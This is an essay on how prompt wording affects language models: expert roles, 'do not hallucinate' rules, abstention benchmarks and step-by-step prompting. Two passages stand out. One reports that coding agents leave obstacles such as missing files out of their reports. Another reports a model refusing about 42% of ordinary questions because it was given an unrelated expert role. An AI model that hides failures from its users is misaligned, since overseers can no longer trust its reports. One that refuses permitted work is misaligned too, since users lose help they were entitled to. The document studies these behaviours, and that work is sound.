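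Schulhoff ran a less formal test that makes the expert role look even worse. He gave GPT-4 Turbo about 2,000 MMLU questions under a dozen roles, including a "Genius" who never makes mistakes and an "Idiot" who can't solve problems. The Idiot scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the Genius, which did worst of all the prompts he tried. If the model got about 80% of the questions right, two unrelated samples of that size would typically differ by 1.3 points through chance alone, so the gap is weak evidence that insults help, but it does count against the expectation that the Genius would win easily.

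*Playing Pretend*, the fourth of the Wharton reports, tested roles on harder questions. Basil and colleagues used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro in engineering, law and chemistry, with 25 tries at each. One of the twelve conditions was a baseline with no added role, though it kept the mildly flattering system prompt of the earlier reports. In eight others, the prompt described the model as a world-class expert in a particular field, from physics to history. In the last three, the model was described as a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

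On GPQA Diamond, no expert role produced a significant gain on any model. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised its score by 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). This gain would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0028 even if one counts only the 18 comparisons from testing three ignorant roles on six models. Basil and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of that model. It is a useful warning, because a gain of that size from an expert role would have looked like proof that expert roles work.

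On MMLU-Pro, expert roles brought no significant improvement for five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better with all five expert roles reported for that test. The engineering expert role raised its score by 8.9 points. The same model did nearly 10 points better on MMLU-Pro questions after the story about a mother with cancer, so its baseline score on this test may be unusually easy to beat. Extra text can't be the whole explanation, since the layperson and toddler roles lowered its score. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such benefit from expert roles, so advice based on the older model would not have helped users of the newer one.

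Basil and colleagues tested whether expert roles give models access to specialized knowledge. If they do, a model told it is a physics expert should do better on physics questions than one told it is an economist. The study compared expert roles in the question's field, a neighboring field and an unrelated one. On GPQA Diamond, none of the three did significantly better than the baseline.

Giving the model an expert role unrelated to the question caused a different problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 tries per question, or about 42%, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. The role didn't change the model's knowledge, but the model responded as if limited to the role's field. A user who sets up a "world-class historian" in custom instructions and later asks about a chemical reaction could get a refusal without knowing why.

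The three ignorant roles also lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, an article in the business school's own magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that four of the six models were less accurate in the toddler role. The models did respond to roles, so ignoring the instruction can't explain why the expert roles didn't help. A likelier reason is that a model can hold back knowledge to play a toddler but can't produce knowledge it lacks to play a physicist. Expert roles could still have helped the models use knowledge they had but weren't applying, but there seems to have been little of it on these questions.

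*Principled Personas* (2025) tested roles across several tasks and models, and found that expert roles often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. This result is more favorable than Wharton's, though it includes cases where the role made no difference. The paper also found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a color, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. Giving the expert a name and a life story may therefore make the model's answers worse.

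### Better emails, worse arithmetic

Expert roles might help with work that science and law exams don't test. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) looked for such benefits in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* by testing the same 12 roles on several kinds of task. Eight were experts, including a writer, a mathematician and a coder, and the other four included a critic and a "Safety Monitor". Each role description came in three lengths. The tests were MMLU, MT-Bench (in which another model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10) and three sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

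On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, long expert roles raised the grades in five of eight categories:

| MT-Bench category | Change with a long expert role |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Writing, roleplay | Improved |
| Math | −0.10 |
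| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

The Safety Monitor role had the clearest benefit. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, it raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The role is more like an instruction to be careful than a claim of expertise.

In one example, the prompt requested an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a role, the model wrote two sentences, which got 7 out of 10. When told it was a writing expert, it included a subject line, a polite opening and three specific points for the supervisor to comment on, and got 9. Another prompt asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. The model correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when told it was a math expert, it got the answer wrong because it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3 instead of one.

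Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the stage of training a task depends on. In their account, a role helps with what a model learned in post-training, such as format, tone and refusing harmful requests, but hurts its recall of facts learned earlier. They suggest this may be because the extra instructions make the model focus on following directions rather than recalling facts. They also acknowledge that the science expert adds no factual knowledge and scores better because its structured format suits the model doing the grading, so a higher score in the "science" category doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at science.

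The pattern is less regular when the paper compares models one by one. In this comparison, which gives slightly different numbers from the main investigation, each model answers with its default system prompt and then with an expert role matched to the category:

| Model | MMLU, default | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, default | MT-Bench, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
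| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

The MMLU scores fell for all five models, which supports the claim about lost accuracy. The evidence for a benefit to style is weaker. Mistral's grades fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay, where a role should help most. Many of the changes are also small relative to the uncertainty. For instance, Qwen's coding grade fell from 7.40 ± 0.58 to 6.75 ± 1.0.

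On MMLU's social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Forgetting doesn't explain a score that low, because a model that had forgotten some facts would still do at least as well as guessing. More likely, Llama often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it stayed in character and discussed the question instead of choosing a letter. The drop would matter to anyone who needs a letter, but it is weak evidence of what the model knew.

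The choice of expert hardly mattered for the two R1 models in the table, which are reasoning models. Every role, whatever its field, tended to raise their grades in reasoning, coding and science. Averaged over all categories, R1-Llama scored 6.73 with matched experts and 6.75 with the average role. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured prompt triggers the kind of reasoning these models were trained to do. A user who tried only the coding expert on a coding problem would see an improvement and attribute it to the expertise.

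All of these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are much less capable than the ones behind popular chatbots, so the large losses may not carry over to more capable models. The Wharton report found mostly small effects from expert roles in bigger models, apart from the refusals.

Putting "You are an expert" in custom instructions applies the role to every request. Hu and colleagues also built a system, PRISM, that keeps the benefits of roles while using them selectively. A model writes practice requests for each role, answers them with and without the role, and judges which answer is better. It judges each pair in both orders, to avoid favoring whichever answer comes first, and keeps the expert's answer only if it is judged better both times. A small add-on is trained to reproduce the kept answers without the role prompt, and a switch is trained to decide when to use the add-on.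 With Qwen, the switch used it for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of the safety requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the overall score rose to 73.5, compared with 71.8 by default and 72.2 with matched experts on every request.

### Knowledge or manner

A defender of role prompts can reply that accuracy is the wrong test, because a role is supposed to set the tone, audience and focus. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the Wharton report, partly agrees. He told Knowledge at Wharton that roles matter less for factual work today but are "still immensely useful", because the response differs so much with the type of work.

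Assigning a role changes a model's behavior more than rewording the prompt does. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 roles and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", then compared the results on questions about facts, beliefs and values. For every model and set of questions, the results varied more between roles than between paraphrases.

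An example in Anthropic's early guide shows how a role can change the manner of an answer. Claude explains why the sky is blue, first as a kindergarten teacher and then as a physics professor. The teacher describes tiny gas molecules scattering blue light and compares the sky to a big colorful painting, while the professor brings in Rayleigh scattering and wavelengths. Both answers are right, so they would score the same on a multiple-choice test, but a parent with a five-year-old would clearly prefer the teacher's. The parent could also get that answer by asking for an explanation suited to a five-year-old, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from a job title.

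This reply is a good defense of Anthropic's current wording and OpenAI's job descriptions, but not of the older promises of better math or Google's definition of a persona as expertise to draw from. The last two are claims about what the model gets right, so accuracy tests are a fair way to check them.

The two beliefs are easy to confuse because users notice a change in manner at once but usually can't tell whether accuracy has changed. Suppose a user asks about a tax deduction, gets a casual paragraph, and tries again with "You are a senior tax attorney". The new answer has headings, cites the relevant kind of rule and warns about exceptions, so it looks like the work of someone who knows more. If both answers get the deduction wrong, the user will probably trust the second one longer. The grading model in Hu and colleagues' experiment similarly gave structured answers higher scores.

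A role prompt therefore suggests different beliefs depending on the request that follows it. A person who asks for a kindergarten teacher's explanation most likely believes, correctly, that a role changes the style of the answer. Someone who tells the model it is a "world-class physicist" and then asks a question with a single correct answer seems to believe that the role makes the model more knowledgeable, which the Wharton results don't support. But the writer may have no theory and may only be following advice from the company that made the model.

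## Telling the model not to guess

An anti-guessing rule tells a model that if it doesn't know the answer, it should say so or not answer. The rule is meant to prevent hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. The shortest version is "do not hallucinate", and its best-known user is Apple.

In August 2024, a Reddit user searched the files of a test version of macOS and found what looked like the system prompts for Apple's new AI features. *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) reproduces one for answering email. The model receives a draft reply, some questions and the user's answers, and must combine them in at most 50 words. The prompt ends: "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." Willison found this and Apple's use of "please" amusing.

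The headline of Laptop Mag's *Apple Intelligence offers genius solution to combat AI's biggest flaw* was sarcastic, although the article accepted that a reminder at the end of a prompt might be enough to keep the model on track. According to heise online's *AI*, the instruction caused controversy in AI forums, and some experts doubted that a model could follow it reliably. The sarcasm has a reasonable basis, since a model can obey the instruction only if it can tell when it is making something up, in which case it shouldn't need the instruction.

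Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, had the same gut reaction and then changed his mind. In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (yoavg, 2024), he argued that a model needs two things to follow any instruction. It must be able to do what the instruction asks, which here means that something inside it differs between recalling a fact and improvising one. It must also connect the words of the instruction to that internal difference.

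For the first condition, Goldberg pointed to experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's inner layers whether a statement was false or a question unanswerable. Training can meet the second condition. If developers show a model enough pairs of answers to requests containing "don't hallucinate", and reward the answer that sticks to what the model knows, the model learns to connect the phrase with that internal signal. Goldberg thought developers of recent commercial models had probably done this because the term was so popular, but he had no inside knowledge.

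His argument shows only that the instruction could work. One reader replied that they used it "with much success", but they also gave models source texts to rely on and had them review their own drafts, and either step could explain the success. Apple's prompt is also for an easier task than most, because the facts for the reply are in the email and the user's answers, and the model only has to avoid adding to them. A user who asks an unaided model for a court case or a birthday is relying on its memory.

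Goldberg wondered why, if developers can train a model to hallucinate less on request, they don't train it to do so all the time. He suspected that constant caution has drawbacks that developers want to avoid.

### Why models guess

Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) traces hallucinations to both pretraining and post-training.

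In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling well from examples because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. A model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like will produce a plausible date whether or not it has seen the right one. The researchers prove that the error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

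The number of facts the model has seen only once matters because it indicates how many it hasn't seen at all. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet on the list.

This result applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Post-training could then teach it to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But developers compare versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, and most of these give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which the Wharton researchers used to study threats and roles in prompts. On such a test, a random guess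 at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. However, o4-mini ranks slightly higher by the share of questions answered correctly.

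This account uses incentives to explain why guessing survives, but nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical models under different grading schemes and shown that the one with penalties guesses less in ordinary use. The researchers' opening example also suggests that adding a few words to a prompt may not help. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. "If you know" was an instruction not to guess, though a mild one that a reader could take for politeness.

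### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a mistake costs. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so answering has an expected score above zero exactly when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t.

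With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty as 2, an error corrected in the *Nature* version.) If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, the choice makes no difference. Ordinary test grading corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

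"Do not guess" doesn't specify a confidence threshold. Taken literally, it sets t at 1, so a model that is never completely certain would never answer. Users don't want that, so the model has to set its own threshold, and the right one depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

They tested stated thresholds on four models with the SimpleQA questions. The table gives each model's average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The prompt mentions the scoring only in the second column. In the third, the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent.

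| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Not stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Telling the models how answers would be scored helped every one of them, which is good evidence that a rule against guessing can help when it includes a number. But asking twice without any rule worked about as well or better, and doing both gave the highest scores.

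The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores when they answered only once, which is worse than they would have done by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The opposite instruction, to make its best guess every time, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. By default, then, the model was withholding some answers that would have been right. This is the drawback Goldberg suspected, and a user with a standing rule against guessing faces it on every question.

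### A benchmark with the rule built in

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tells every model it ranks on its AA-Omniscience test not to guess (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has a short, exact answer, and the models can't search for it. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The system prompt tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

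A second model sorts the replies into four groups. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking counts as not attempted. If p is the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, the hallucination rate is

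i/(p + i + a).

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 60 correct, 4 partially correct, 18 incorrect and 18 not attempted. Its hallucination rate is 18/(4 + 18 + 18) = 18/40, or 45%. The share of its answers that were incorrect is lower, at 18 out of 82, or 22%.

A second invented model gets 20 questions right and 16 wrong and abstains on 64. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it answered 16 of the 80 questions it didn't get right, but 16 of its 36 answers (44%) are wrong. The second model is better at abstaining when it can't answer correctly, but its answers are less likely to be true than the first model's.

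The first results, from November 2025, show something similar. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed much less often than GPT-5, with a hallucination rate of 26% compared with 81%, but it also got only 16% of all questions right, compared with GPT-5's 39%. When Haiku did answer, it was no more reliable. Leaving partially correct answers aside, these figures imply that about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

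Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers, which can change the results, so the table includes the setting where Artificial Analysis specifies one.

| Date | Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | High | 81% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | None specified | 64% |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | None specified | 26% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
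| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The 2025 figures are from Jackson and colleagues. Artificial Analysis published the rate for Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The two Gemini rates also appear on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are rough. The change probably affects the hallucination rate less than the overall score, because the rate excludes questions that a model gets right.

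The late 2026 models all received the same instruction, and their rates range from 4% to 59%. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so this tendency hasn't disappeared as models have become more capable.

Here too, a lower hallucination rate comes with fewer right answers. The leaderboard's net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus gives six or seven more right answers but about a dozen more wrong ones. Someone brainstorming for a pub quiz might prefer Opus. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

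### A refusal threshold under one prompt

Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the Wharton reports, rightly objects that the benchmark measures a refusal threshold under one fixed prompt. If two models have learned the same facts and estimate their confidence equally well, but one answers whenever it is at least 30% confident and the other only above 80%, the first will have a much higher hallucination rate. A prompt that set the threshold at 80% might make them behave alike. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is neither the share of its statements that are false nor a fixed property of the model.

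The prompt is also vague in the way that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the best strategy is to answer only when more than 50% confident. But the prompt doesn't specify how much better admitting ignorance is than being wrong, so a model that answers at 40% confidence breaks no explicit rule.

Still, users write their rules this vaguely. Someone who adds "if you don't know, say so" to their custom instructions creates roughly the same situation as the benchmark, in which models responded differently from one another. It would help that user to know what threshold a model adopts when nobody specifies one.

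The more serious limitation is that AA-Omniscience gives every model the rule, so its results can't show how much the rule reduces guessing. Without the rule, GPT-6.2 Astra might have guessed on 90% of the questions it couldn't answer, or on 59%, as it did with the rule. Measuring the effect requires studies that vary the instruction.

### Changing the instruction

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested Goldberg's first condition directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and measured the probability a model gave to the option it chose. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, not answering. They also warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

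GPT-4o's confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain in the second, much better than the question's difficulty or subject. To check that confidence affected the decision to abstain, the researchers found the pattern of activity that distinguished confident from unconfident cases in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with openly available weights. Strengthening the pattern reduced abstention to 7.0%, and pushing it the opposite way raised abstention to 66.5%. So at least this model has an internal signal of confidence and uses it to decide whether to answer.

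Without the fifth option, GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option and the warning, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and it abstained on 566. That is 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. Part of the drop in right answers may be due to the warning about questions without a correct answer, which was false because every question had one.

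The researchers also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds made the models abstain more often and made their remaining answers more accurate. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even if the stated threshold was only about 46%. The models in the *Nature* experiment were less cautious than instructed. They were different models and had to recall answers instead of choosing from four, so a user can't assume that a stated percentage has the same effect on every model or in every task.

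Wording mattered a great deal for Gemma. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on it. Gemma abstained on less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. The paraphrase they chose replaced "First rate on a scale of 0–100" with "Begin by judging on a 0–100 scale" and made similar small changes elsewhere.

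In Goldberg's terms, Gemma met the first condition all along, but the original wording wasn't connected to the signal. This is a problem for prompting folklore, which can come from generalizing from a single sentence. Someone who tried the first prompt on Gemma would have concluded that anti-guessing rules are useless, while someone who tried one of the better paraphrases would have recommended it to everyone.

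A model may also abstain for reasons that have little to do with how sure it is. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models logic problems and asked whether each conclusion was true or false. When the prompt added "Unknown" as a third option, average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

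The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it nearly as often as "Unknown". One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches models to imitate the look of abstention. In about 41% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown", its written reasoning had reached the right conclusion.

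They also asked the models the withheld questions again without the extra option, and the models got about 66% right. They take this as proof that the models could answer and wrongly declined. But guessing would get 50% of true-or-false questions right, so if the models solved some of these problems and guessed on the rest, they solved only about a third. Under Kalai's rule with a 75% threshold, withholding answers that are right 66% of the time is correct.

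"Unknown" is also ambiguous in logic, where it can mean that the premises neither prove nor disprove a conclusion. The collections that supplied the problems use the label in that sense. A model that picked it may have failed to find a proof and reported that none exists. When asked, the models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the problem being unanswerable. Still, the experiment shows that simply offering the option to abstain changes what a model does, though the effect was smaller in larger models. Users shouldn't treat every "I can't determine this" as a considered judgment.

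A small test in ivomac's *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* comes closer to what users do. Nine open models answered 247 obscure questions based on random Wikipedia pages, once with only formatting instructions and once with permission to leave the answer blank if they didn't know. With permission, the models withdrew 17.4% of their wrong answers and 9.5% of their right ones. The difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 11.8, so the models weren't just leaving blanks at random.

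Whether the permission is worthwhile depends on how often the model answers correctly. If it gets 50 of 100 questions right, the permission removes about nine wrong answers and five right ones. If it gets 80 right and the two percentages stay the same, the permission removes between three and four wrong answers and between seven and eight right ones. At these rates, it removes more right answers than wrong ones once a model gets more than about 65% of the questions right. However, the percentages vary between models. Llama-405B and Qwen-72B were among the most selective, while the GPT-oss models showed no sign of withdrawing a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

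Instructions not to guess work best when the model has a text to check against. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of them with source material that lacked the answer or contradicted itself. With no special instruction, the models gave unsupported answers to 30–50% of the questions. When the prompt told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, that fell to 0–6%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each refused one of the ten answerable questions.

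These effects are much larger than those in the Wikipedia test. Looking for an answer in a paragraph is a reading task, and the model doesn't have to judge the reliability of its own memory. Apple's email prompt sets the same kind of task, so the company had better grounds for its instruction than the jokes implied. The weakest of Hintsanen's models followed the rule less well. In another test of 100 questions without any source material, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, as the instruction required, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 62 times.

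### Reporting what went wrong

A coding agent can bluff without saying anything false. If a file it needs is missing, it can deliver a workaround without telling the user that the file was missing, and the user will assume that everything went as planned.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI says instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

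This is about as close as a developer comes to endorsing the habit. OpenAI found an unwanted disposition in models it had trained and used a written instruction to counter it, much as a user would. The instruction is also easier to follow than "do not hallucinate". An agent that has tried to open a missing file has the error message in its session record, so it can report what happened without estimating how sure it is. Users who require coding agents to verify their work before calling it finished rely on the same advantage.

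### Errors that come with confidence

Telling a model to answer only when it is sure won't catch mistakes it makes with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found cases where a model could consistently answer a question correctly, but a seemingly trivial change to the prompt made it give a false answer with high certainty.

How often this happens in current models depends on how well they distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, and researchers disagree about whether that ability is improving. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models have become more reliable on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at making this distinction. The later results for Gemini 4 Carbon are hard to reconcile with a strong version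 of this view. If it gives about 59 right answers for every 5 wrong ones, it must be making the distinction rather well, since a model that abstained at random would get a much larger share of its answers wrong. Other leading models are still far from doing this as well.

Users can get some evidence of a model's uncertainty by repeating a question, without relying on the model to flag it. Facts a model has learned tend to come out the same way each time, while invented ones vary, as Kalai's three birthdays did. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked models the same question directly and in versions broken into steps. Disagreement between the answers was a better sign of error than the standard uncertainty measures they compared it with. Users can do a rough version of this by rephrasing the question in a new conversation. Agreement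 doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because confident errors of the kind Simhi and colleagues describe may also recur.

People who write "don't guess" are therefore right to treat guessing as a disposition, whereas those who write "you are a world-class physicist" tend to mistake knowledge for one. Models that know similar amounts differ in how much they guess. Instructions can change how much a model guesses, and in at least some models guessing depends on an internal signal that the instruction can affect. The instruction is more likely to work if it specifies how sure the model should be before answering and what to do when it is less sure, and if the model has a source to check.

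It is a mistake to trust the answers that remain, because they are only slightly more likely to be true. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. At the average rates from the test on nine open models, permission to leave blanks removes about seven of the 40 wrong answers and six of the 60 right ones, which leaves 54 right and 33 wrong. The chance that an answer is true rises from 60% to 62%. A lawyer who has told the model not to make up citations, and has since seen it decline a few times, may well feel that the ones it does supply have passed some kind of check, but she still has to look them up.

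## Telling the model to slow down or work harder

Users who think a model is answering too hastily or doing too little often tell it to think step by step, take a deep breath or stop being lazy. The early evidence for "Let's think step by step" was far stronger than for any threat or expert role. The phrase worked so well that developers trained later models to write out their steps without being told to.

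### Why "step by step" worked

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested the phrase "Let's think step by step" mainly on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The largest version of Google's PaLM model improved by similar amounts. Other researchers' earlier method of putting worked examples in the prompt still did better, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith with eight examples, but someone had to write the examples for each kind of task.

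Kojima and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had already written it, rather than giving it as an order. They let the model continue from there, since text that begins this way usually goes on to list steps. They then gave the steps back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that it would finish with a number.

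Writing out the steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces. In one GSM8K problem, Beatrix has 30 books, Alannah has 20 more than Beatrix, and Queen has a fifth more than Alannah. To answer immediately, the model must work out the total, 140, before writing anything. If it first writes that Alannah has 50 books, it can use that number to work out that Queen has 60, then add the three numbers. The intermediate text gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), each step is then easy enough for ordinary next-word prediction.

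If this explanation is right, the phrase should help only with problems that have steps to write down. It made little difference on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. It also did little for small models, which tend to get the steps wrong. On StrategyQA, another commonsense test, most of the rise in accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% came from an awkward way of asking for the final answer. When the researchers ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The MultiArith gain remained under the same check.

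Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 openings on MultiArith, including these:

| Opening of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| No added phrase | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The prompt "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step," though it doesn't mention thinking. It only makes the model likely to continue with a list of steps. A user who believed the famous phrase made a rushing model concentrate would have been mostly wrong about why it worked, even though it did improve the results.

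### A deep breath

The phrase "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" came from an automated search. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used one model to generate phrases and another to solve GSM8K problems with them. At each step, the first model received the best phrases so far with their scores and generated up to eight new ones. It produced the "deep breath" phrase at step 107.

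Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the 1,319 test problems with this phrase, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase. The result made a good story because models don't breathe. But mentioning a breath was clearly not necessary for a high score. Another search found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, about four problems fewer. "Let's do the math!", which the search had found by step 6, scored 78.2% on the smaller set of practice problems.

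The scores also did not follow the meaning of the phrases. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but combining it with the step-by-step phrase, as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", lowered the score to 49.4%, well below either phrase alone.

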